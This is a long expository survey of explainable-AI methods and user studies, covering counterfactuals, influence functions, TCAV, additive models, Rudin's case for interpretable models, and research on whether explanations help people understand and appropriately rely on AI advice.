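A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have got the applicant her loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people affected by automated decisions, who could use the result without understanding the model. The search takes her application x, the model f and the score she needs, y′. It keeps the model fixed and looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

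λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises applications that miss the required score, and the second penalises distance from the original application. The program increases λ until the altered application's score is close enough to the required one.

Someone has to decide how to measure distance, since changing debt by £1,000 and changing income by £1,000 are not equally large changes. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much it typically varies between people, and add up the results.

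Suppose the applicant could reach 0.50 by owing £2,000 less, by earning £8,000 more, or by doing half of each. If debt typically varies by £4,000 and income by £10,000, the distances are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.65. The first is the smallest, so she reads that she would have got the loan if she had owed £10,000 instead of £12,000.

All three answers are true of the model, and the choice among them depends on the distance formula. If the program squared each change before adding, the distances would be 0.25, 0.64 and about 0.22, and it would recommend half of each change. If debts typically varied by only £2,000, the debt change would have a distance of 1.0 under the original formula, and the program would recommend the higher income. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add the changes without squaring because this tends to alter few features, making the advice easier to follow. They also recommend showing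 people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may be useless to them.

In one test, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Researchers then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With a crude formula for measuring the size of a change, the search proposed a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. For Black students, it changed their race to white. A student can't change her race, but she can use this result as evidence that the model treats her differently because of it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the model ignores race, because a feature can affect the decision without appearing in the nearest counterfactual.

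Even sensible advice may fail in practice. The search changes only income, but a person who moves to a better-paid job will also have spent less time with her employer. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". For example, if the applicant pays off £2,000 of debt with money from her sister, her score may rise although she is no more likely to repay the bank. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

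Counterfactuals work badly for images because a program can often change a neural network's answer by altering many pixels too slightly for anyone to see. A doctor given such an image to explain a pneumonia score would learn nothing about the lungs from it.

### Similar cases and influential training records

Some methods explain an output by showing other cases. In the simplest version, a program measures the distance between the new application and stored ones, then shows the closest ones and their outcomes. An applicant can check whether the people shown resemble her, but not which similarities affected the model's output or whether the model made any such comparison.

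Influence functions rank the training records by how much each one affected a particular output. The obvious way to find out is to remove one record, retrain the model and compare the scores, but with 100,000 records that would take 100,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the result from the model that already exists. If L(z) is the model's error on training record z, giving that record slightly more weight changes the output f(x) at a rate of

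−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The calculation has three steps. ∇L(z) measures how the error on the record changes with each model parameter. H⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix describing the curvature of the total training error, converts this into the shift in the parameters that the extra weight would cause. ∇f(x) then converts that shift into a change in the output. Removing the record changes the output by approximately the opposite amount, divided by the number of records.

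The user sees a list of records with the most influential at the top. An engineer investigating why a telephone applicant was refused might find that the list is full of defaulters from the badly run sales campaign. She would then know where the fault came from, which a feature attribution wouldn't show. The method also gives an approximate answer to the past borrower who asks how deleting her data would change the model.

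The estimate assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error and that the error changes smoothly around it. These assumptions often don't hold for large neural networks, so the estimate may differ from the result of retraining the model. A single record rarely matters much in a large dataset. Hundreds of similar records may matter together, but the engineer has to work out herself what they have in common. The lender can't show the list to an applicant without revealing other people's finances.

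### Concept tests

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a neural network's output responds to an idea that a person has chosen. Suppose a radiologist suspects that the pneumonia network uses the metal tag. With an engineer's help, she would:

1. Collect some radiographs that show the tag and some random ones.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that the network computes at one of its internal layers.
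3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. The direction in which images become more "tag-like" is the concept activation vector.
4. Take a set of pneumonia images and calculate, for each, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's pneumonia score.
5. Repeat the procedure with random images in place of the tagged ones, to check that the result is not due to chance.

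The TCAV score is the share of images in step 4 for which the pneumonia score would rise. If it is 0.9 and the random groups score around 0.5, the network probably responds to the tag, or to something that appears with it. If all the tagged examples came from portable machines, the vector may represent portable machines instead. The TCAV score doesn't measure how much the pneumonia score would rise for each image.

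A concept test checks only the concepts that someone thought to name. A hospital could test cloudy areas, heart size and rib shadows, get sensible results for all three, and still not know that the network uses the tag. TCAV therefore suits someone who already suspects a particular fault. Researchers have planted faults in models to test whether explanations also reveal faults that users don't suspect.

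### Additive models

An additive model has the form

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

Each f is a curve that the lender can plot, and b is a constant. An explainable boosting machine learns the curves over many rounds by fitting very small decision trees to the remaining errors, one feature at a time. The trees for debt add up to the debt curve. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum of b and the values from the curves is usually in log-odds, which the program converts into a probability.

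The applicant can read from the debt curve exactly what would happen if she owed £2,000 less. The engineer can see whether the curve for telephone applications is higher than it should be. Bordt and colleagues note that some questions still need other methods. The curves alone don't show whether the model, once in use, will discriminate against a disadvantaged group, because that also depends on who applies.

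Two curves could not reproduce the small loan model. Learning the applicant's income raised her score by 0.20 when her debt was unknown, but by only 0.05 when it was known. If the features are independent, an additive model would give the same increase both times. An explainable boosting machine can include terms for pairs of features, each of which the lender would plot as a coloured map instead of a curve. A model with dozens of these maps is not easy to read. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can take in a linear model with hundreds of coefficients.

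### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her first premise is that readable models are often just as accurate on structured data such as credit records. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. A model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

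Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a readable model.

But "probably" does not guarantee that such a model exists for a given problem, and Rudin accepts that finding it can take a lot of computing power and expert time. The premise is also harder to defend for images. Rudin's example is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones researchers built them from. A viewer can see which parts matched, but not whether colour, shape or something else made them similar, because the network calculates similarity from its internal activations.

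The second premise is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be identical to the model, and we wouldn't need the original. When an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. It may even match the model's outputs while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

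This is a good argument against explanations that imitate a whole model, but not against a counterfactual, which makes one claim about one application and can be exactly true. Rudin thinks counterfactuals are inadequate because the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest for the person to make. One applicant might find it easier to get a better job than to pay off £2,000. Showing several counterfactuals would partly solve this.

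Her third premise is that even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. She shows two heat maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither can explain why the network chose one label over the other. This is a strong objection to heat maps, but a weaker one to explanations that compare two outputs.

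The last premise is that opaque models cause problems that matter when a lot is at stake. If something goes wrong, engineers have to examine both the model and the explanation. People also find it hard to combine an opaque score with other information. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She considers the extra work of building a readable model small compared with the harm a flawed model can do.

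Companies may disagree, because they can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. They also worry that people will game a published model. Rudin replies that people should only be able to game a well-designed score by really improving, for example by becoming more creditworthy. Paying off a debt meets that standard, but applying online to avoid a rule that penalizes telephone applications does not. If a lender published such a rule, though, people would probably object to it quickly.

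Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker proposal is that organisations should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This is easier to defend because it doesn't assume a readable model will do as well. The case for it is strongest for loan decisions and other tasks that use tabular data. A large language model can write out reasons for its answers, but those reasons are only further output, and nobody has built a readable equivalent of such a model.

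An interpretable model reveals its faults only to people who look at the right part and realise that something is wrong, and in experiments such models have sometimes made mistakes harder for users to notice. Rudin therefore goes too far when she claims that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have made the fault in Zech and colleagues' network impossible to miss.

### Methods that disagree

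Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, even when none of them has made a mistake. The applicant's four scores are enough to produce an example:

| Calculation | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature when the model knows nothing | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Remove the feature when the model knows both | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Average the two (Shapley value) | +0.125 | −0.175 |

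Income matters twice as much as debt according to the first calculation, while debt matters five times as much as income according to the second. Both describe the model correctly, because "which feature matters more?" is too vague to have one answer. Bordt and colleagues conclude from such differences that feature attribution methods can't all be measuring the same thing.

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) list further causes of disagreement. LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, and two programs may implement the same method differently or use different settings. Results can also vary between runs of the same program. Martens and colleagues mention a case in which rerunning SHAP with a new random seed changed which features it listed as important. But if two similar applicants get different explanations, the model may be treating them differently,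 and then the explanations should differ.

Disagreement between methods confuses users, and Bove and colleagues report that some simply choose the most popular method. The disagreement also gives a company some freedom to choose the explanation that suits it. A lender that wanted to draw attention away from how it treats debt could report the first row of the table without lying. Asking a more specific question solves part of the problem. For example, the question "What would the score be if the model knew only her income?" has one answer, 0.70, once the lender has said how it averages over debts.

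### Generalising from a few explanations

People usually read local explanations because they want to know how the model behaves in general. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show in *ExSum* how badly this can mislead them. They studied a language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had a score of −0.02. A reader might infer that the model gives a lot of weight to very positive words and ignores words like "for".

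Zhou and colleagues turned these impressions into rules and checked them on other sentences. Words more positive than "memorable" should have scored at least 0.48, but they did so only 3.1% of the time. To make the rule right about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, so the rule then meant little more than that positive words rarely count as negative. Common words like "for" stayed within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time.

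These figures come from one model and one explanation method, so the error may be smaller elsewhere. But a loan officer who has seen debt count heavily against three applicants could make the same error when she predicts how it will affect others. She should write down what she expects and ask an engineer to check it on a few hundred other applications. Some methods make this easier by specifying which cases an explanation covers. An anchor, for example, is a rule like "if debt is over £11,000 and income is under £42,000, the model nearly always refuses", and it doesn't apply to anyone outside those limits.

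The table matches each method with a question that it can answer and one that people may wrongly expect it to answer.

| Method | What it computes | Question it can answer | Question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A linear formula fitted to altered copies of one input | Which parts of this input affect the output when a program removes or alters them? | How does the model treat very different inputs? |
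| SHAP | Each feature's average contribution over all orders | How can we divide the difference between this score and the average? | What should the applicant change? |
| Counterfactual | The nearest input with the desired output | What change would have altered this decision? | Which features played no part in it? |
| Similar cases | Distances to stored cases | Which known cases look most like this one? | Which similarity did the model use? |
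| Influence functions | The estimated effect of reweighting each training record | Which records pushed the model towards this output? | What do those records have in common? |
| TCAV | The share of inputs whose score rises in a concept's direction | Does the model respond to this concept? | Does it respond to something nobody has named? |
| Additive model | A curve for each feature, and sometimes maps for pairs | How does the score change with each feature? | Will the model treat groups fairly in use? |

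## Whether users understand explanations, and whether satisfaction shows it

An explanation method can compute exactly what it should and still give people a wrong idea of the model. For example, the loan applicant who sees −0.175 next to her debt may conclude that paying some of it off would get her the loan. Researchers check whether people understand an explanation by testing their understanding or by asking them how well they understand it, and the two approaches often give different results.

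### Three ways to test understanding

Besides forward simulation, in which a participant predicts the model's output, researchers use counterfactual simulation. The participant sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts what the model would do if part of the input changed, such as whether the lender would still refuse the applicant if the applicant owed £2,000 less. Hoffman and colleagues mention an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which explanations helped people with this kind of question. Researchers can also ask the participant to describe the rule the model follows.

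Prediction is close to what many people mean by understanding. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned, unprompted, being able to predict it. But people can do well at forward simulation by knowing the subject instead of the model. A radiologist who reads lungs well could predict many of the pneumonia model's scores without suspecting that it uses the metal tag. A researcher would learn more by testing her on images that the model gets wrong.

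The explanation can also reveal the answer. A participant who sees the base value and all the SHAP scores can add them up to get the model's output. She may still have no idea what the model would do with another applicant.

Addition won't help a participant with counterfactual simulation, but common sense might, since most people would guess that owing less improves an applicant's chances. The test also covers only the changes the researcher thought of. If no question varies the method of application, a participant can get full marks without knowing that the model penalises telephone applications.

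A question about the rule gives her a chance to mention the telephone. However, some people can use a pattern without being able to describe it, and others can state a rule but not apply it. Somebody also has to mark the answers. When two researchers independently marked 200 such answers for Baer and colleagues, they disagreed about 27 at first.

### Heat maps that were wrong by a known amount

Baer and colleagues studied how correct an explanation has to be for people to learn from it. Nobody knows the fully correct explanation of a real neural network's output, so they simulated both the data and the AI. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at line graphs. Each line contained either a peak that made it Class A or a valley that made it Class B. The rest of the line was random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell which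 one counted. A heat map highlighted the part of the line the AI had supposedly used.

The four groups differed only in the position of the heat map. In one group, it was centred on the peak or valley that counted. In the others, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 graphs, seeing the correct answer after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. Even a perfect heat map showed only where to look, not whether the line had a peak or a valley there, so it didn't give the answer away. Someone who guessed would get half of the answers right on average.

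| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People clearly did worse with heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with perfect ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a measured fall of 6.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more, but people were already close to guessing at 70%, so their performance had little room to fall.

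The group with perfect heat maps averaged 69%, but its scores were split. Fewer than half, 23 of 51 people, got 16 or more of the 20 graphs right, which someone guessing has only about a 0.6% chance of doing. Many of the others scored around 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. So worse heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing.

Some participants may not have known how to use a heat map. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting. One answered that it "focused on the hot areas". These participants had apparently not connected the colours with the shape of the line underneath.

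Participants who predicted the system's answers well didn't always describe its rule correctly either. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heat maps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the line's overall trend and how much it varied. The nine may have learned to match the highlighted shape to a class without realising that this was the whole rule, or they may have struggled to describe it. An auditor who predicts a model well but believes that it follows the trend will describe it wrongly in her report.

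In the 85% group, 17 people named the right rule, but only eight of them got 16 or more graphs right. Lenient marking may explain some of this, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Imprecise heat maps may also have made the rule harder to apply for people who knew it.

Every participant had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the bad maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. The rule was also simpler than the rules most real models use, and real explanations can go wrong in ways other than being shifted sideways.

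A more important limitation for studying faults is that the simulated AI never made a mistake. A correct heat map therefore showed both what the AI used and what it should have used. For the pneumonia model, a correct heat map would highlight the tag, and the doctor would have to understand that the model uses the tag and also realise that it shouldn't. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation accurately reveals it.

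### Comparisons of real methods

Colin and colleagues (2022) compared real explanation methods in an experiment that Baer and colleagues describe. Participants studied heat maps of images alongside the AI's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. Methods with higher correctness scores did not clearly help people predict better, and on some datasets they were associated with worse predictions. This may be because the more correct heat maps were also more complicated. Kares and colleagues compared three heat map methods and found that the best method depended on whether they used people's ratings, people's performance or the computed scores.

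We learn more from these studies about methods that people really use, but the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as correctness. Participants could also judge the photographs for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found that people often classified images correctly even when the heat map highlighted the wrong area.

Colin's and Baer's results are compatible, because real methods often differ only slightly in their correctness scores, while Baer's groups were 15 points apart. Even with that gap, one of the steps was inconclusive. An engineer choosing between two methods with similar scores therefore has little reason to expect users to learn more from the higher-scoring one, and would have to test both on people.

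### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also misunderstand a correct explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31: a set of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of ICE curves. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

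For each explanation, the researchers asked four questions:

- Which features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a particular feature raise or lower it?
- What would happen if that feature increased?
- What could the applicant change to get a score of 50?

None of the explanations could answer all four questions. Participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead worked one out from their own assumptions.

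Four of the nine participants thought that SHAP scores showed how changing a feature would affect the result. One of them reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues had proved this inference unsafe. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most. All nine ranked features by the shape or steepness of their ICE curves and expected the curves to hold for other applicants. Data scientists misread explanation tools too, so training does not fully protect people from such errors.

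Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". The explanations leave out the details of how a program produced them, but people need some of those details to know what they can conclude from an explanation.

Giving participants all three explanations at once didn't solve the problem, although together they contained every answer. People tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves, and when the SHAP scores seemed to match, took this as confirmation that ICE curves show importance. The researchers also tried a chatbot that responded to each question with the appropriate explanation. Participants often kept their old misreadings, because the chatbot never told them why those misreadings were wrong.

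The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when the current explanation can't answer their question, gives the reason, and shows an explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only pointed out the limits of the explanation, and the rest had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help.

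| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The reported averages imply that people who saw SHAP scores without a chatbot recognised this about 37% of the time, compared with about 73% after using the full chatbot. Accuracy on the four answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so people had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

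Still, the test probably favoured the chatbot. Its users spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without it. The researchers had also programmed it to correct the misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of misreading. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn the limits of an explanation when something points them out. It doesn't show whether they would remember those limits a month later or recognise the limits of another explanation without being warned.

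### Feeling that one understands

People who fill gaps with assumptions may not notice they are doing it. Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe we understand how something works in more detail than we do. According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues (2021) used this idea to argue that simplified local explanations can make users overestimate their understanding of a model. Researchers can look for the illusion by asking people to rate their understanding, having them apply it, and then asking them to rate it again. If the rating falls, they were probably too confident at first.

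Even a hard test doesn't always make people doubt that they understand an AI. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of those with perfect heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The figure was still 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. People in these two groups had got roughly half their practice predictions wrong on average, and had seen the correct answer each time.

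Schuff and colleagues studied people's feeling that they can predict a system. They wrote 60 statements for a questionnaire and narrowed them to six, using experts and interviews to remove irrelevant and unclear ones. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They showed 200 people 20 examples from a program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program made systematic mistakes with negation, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants predicted its responses to new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

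How predictable people found the program was almost unrelated to how well they predicted it (the correlation was 0.05). Some participants saw each word's importance as a bar chart, and others saw the same information as coloured highlighting. The highlighting led to higher ratings of predictability, but the format made no significant difference to the accuracy of participants' predictions.

The researchers also made two versions of the program partly random. Participants predicted these versions less accurately but felt just as able to predict them. They could have noticed the randomness, because two of the example sentences appeared twice.

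In a separate study, the same questionnaire did detect differences in predictability. Participants saw a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes, and their ratings depended on how many examples they saw and how consistent these were. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the people who read restaurant reviews mistook their own sense of what was positive for knowledge of the program, whereas participants had no prior opinion about the shapes. If this is right, experts are at particular risk of making the same mistake. A doctor with firm opinions about radiographs may feel that she understands any model that usually agrees with her.

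People who found the program more predictable did predict it somewhat better, and those who trusted it more did worse, in a statistical model that included both ratings, the time people took and other factors. The two ratings tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.56, so the feeling of predictability may have become useful only once the analysis had separated it from trust. A manager who sees only high ratings can't make that adjustment.

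### What satisfaction ratings measure

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman, is a widely used questionnaire with seven items. The items cover whether the explanation helps people understand how the AI works, whether it seems detailed and complete enough, how to use the system, and how accurate the system is. Baer and colleagues left out the two items on use and accuracy, which didn't fit their task. They also point out that nobody has validated the scale psychometrically, which would involve checking that it measures what it is supposed to.

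In the study, answers to the five remaining items correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, so people who rated the heat maps highly on one item tended to rate them highly on the others. But averaged across the groups, no item had a correlation above 0.24 with the share of correct predictions. This suggests that the items mostly measured something other than the ability to predict the AI.

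Schuff and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found similar gaps. Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to rate whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", and the ratings did not predict how well people anticipated the system's outputs. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that people can prefer and trust one decision aid even when they perform better with another. Baer and colleagues accept that predicting a model well doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they treat prediction as a minimum requirement, since an explanation that can't help people predict a simple AI is unlikely to help them make decisions with a complicated one.

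The difference between rated and real understanding matters more now that language models can write fluent explanations. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, write texts for seven explanation charts, including SHAP plots and heat maps. They showed the charts to 128 people with and without the texts. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 without the texts and 3.96 with them. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools.

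Nobody tested whether the participants really understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand the charts or only created an illusion of understanding, and the content of the texts makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The researchers had instructed the language model to end each text with how the chart helps real users, so the text about a heat map of a circuit board mentioned that such heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This gives readers a reason to trust the system, but they can't learn from it how the model works. Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, which is surprisingly little for several extra paragraphs, and the difference could be due to chance.

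Researchers could help settle the matter by adding a third condition, in which people read an equally fluent text with no information about the model. If their ratings rose just as much, the information in the original texts could not be the reason. The same doubt applies when people rate a language model's reasoning trace as helpful.

### What clinicians preferred

Experts doing a realistic task are not necessarily better at choosing an explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) worked with ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each clinician reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients. Every case came with a prediction of whether the patient needed to stay in hospital and three explanations: SHAP scores, a small decision tree and a diagram of a Bayesian network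 (a model of how factors influence one another's probabilities).

The clinicians rated two statements adapted from the satisfaction scale, "I find the explanation intuitively understandable" and another about whether the explanation helped them decide. SHAP did best overall. The infectious disease specialists picked it in 72% of cases, while the emergency doctors picked it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts he already used in his head.

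Two clinicians, one from each specialty, rated every patient's explanations, and their ratings never reached moderate agreement. A high rating may therefore depend as much on the clinician as on the explanation.

The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the ten predictions were wrong. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted all five correct ones, they must have accepted at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones on average. We can't tell whether the explanations caused this, because the clinicians didn't record a decision before seeing them and no group worked without them. The wrong predictions may also have been for borderline patients. But the clinicians evidently didn't use their favourite explanation to find most of the errors, and the study never tested whether they understood the model.

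### Why satisfaction is still worth measuring

An explanation has no effect on people who don't read it. The clinicians gave the Bayesian network the lowest ratings, and Bergomi and colleagues report that the two who thought aloud during the survey often skipped it. Two interviews are weak evidence, but a doctor in an emergency department might ignore the most accurate explanation on her screen because she finds it confusing. Designers can use low ratings to spot this problem before they install the system.

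Schuff and colleagues make a similar argument with an example from teaching. Students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of failure. A university that looked only at exam results would not know why students disliked the better classes. An explanation that makes people think hard could be unpopular for the same reason. Its designers would need both test results and ratings to see that they should keep the content but make it easier to accept.

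Ratings might replace a test of understanding if they tracked understanding at least under known conditions. In Baer and colleagues' data, they did so only when the heat maps were fully correct. In that group, the five rating items correlated at 0.28 to 0.43 with the share of correct predictions, while most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Even with fully correct heat maps, the relationship appeared mainly among the 23 people who got at least 16 graphs right. Among the other 28, ratings were almost unrelated to performance. These subgroups are small, and the researchers formed them using the same scores they then tried to explain, so the exact figures are uncertain.

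If the pattern is real, ratings are least useful when people need them most. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't check how correct the model's explanations are, and it doesn't know which of its doctors have understood them. It couldn't learn either of these things from high ratings. It could learn more by giving the doctors a few dozen past cases, including some that the model got wrong, and asking them to predict the model's output.

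## Using a predictive system correctly: accepting its right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones

A doctor who can predict the pneumonia model's output still has to decide whether to accept it for each patient. Researchers study these decisions by giving people AI advice on many cases and counting how often they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But a doctor who has already recognised pneumonia will agree with a correct high score whether or not it influenced her, so her agreement is not evidence that she judged the advice well.

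### Switching and resisting

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get around this problem by asking for two decisions. A participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. The researchers count only the cases where her first decision differed from the advice. In a yes-or-no task, either she or the AI must then have been right, which gives two measures:

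switching rate = (cases where she was wrong, the advice was right, and she switched to it) ÷ (all cases where she was wrong and the advice was right)

resistance rate = (cases where she was right, the advice was wrong, and she kept her answer) ÷ (all cases where she was right and the advice was wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues call the switching rate relative AI reliance and the resistance rate relative self-reliance. Someone who accepts all advice has a switching rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad gets 100% on both.

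Suppose a loan officer reviews past applications and judges which applicants later defaulted. She and the model disagree about 50 of them. The model is right about 40, and she is right about the other 10. The table compares her decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (40 cases) | 24 (60%) | 30 (75%) |
| Resists wrong advice (10 cases) | 7 (70%) | 5 (50%) |
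| Right in the end (50 cases) | 31 (62%) | 35 (70%) |

With explanations, she gets six more cases right by switching to the system's correct answer and two more wrong by accepting its incorrect one. Her accuracy improves, although she has become worse at rejecting wrong advice. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked.

Explanations raise the switching rate by 15 percentage points and lower the resistance rate by 20, so they improve her accuracy only if the disagreements where the model is right outnumber those where she is right by more than four to three. Suppose the model has a fault that makes it overestimate the risk of telephone applications. Among telephone applicants, she might be right in 40 of the 50 disagreements and the model in 10. At the same rates as before, she would decide 34 of them correctly without explanations and only about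 28 with them. Explanations could therefore improve the lender's decisions overall while worsening those about the people affected by the fault.

The example also shows that an improvement in accuracy can mean little. If the officer had accepted the model's answer every time, she would have got 40 of the original 50 cases right. When accuracy is the goal, Schemmer and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

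### Effects on the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked eight reviews it had judged correctly and eight it had judged incorrectly.

Explanations raised the switching rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The resistance rate was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have lowered the resistance rate significantly. But the experiment was too small to support this. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in the resistance rate from a fall of about 10 points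 to a rise of about 5, so the true fall could have been as large as the gain in switching.

Other experiments suggest that the two rates often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples had a higher switching rate than people who saw only feature attributions. But their resistance rate was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

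*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language had a smaller effect, raising appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

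### When the AI is no more accurate than the person

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In all eight studies they list, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study, people spotted fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. Anything that persuades people to accept more advice will raise their accuracy in such a study, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

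The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the US law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each group.

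For each task, one group worked without the AI, another saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw some form of explanation. For the reviews, a program or one of the researchers highlighted the phrases that supported the answer. For the exam questions, a researcher wrote short arguments with the help of a preparation book. Everyone who labelled reviews learned after each one whether their label was right.

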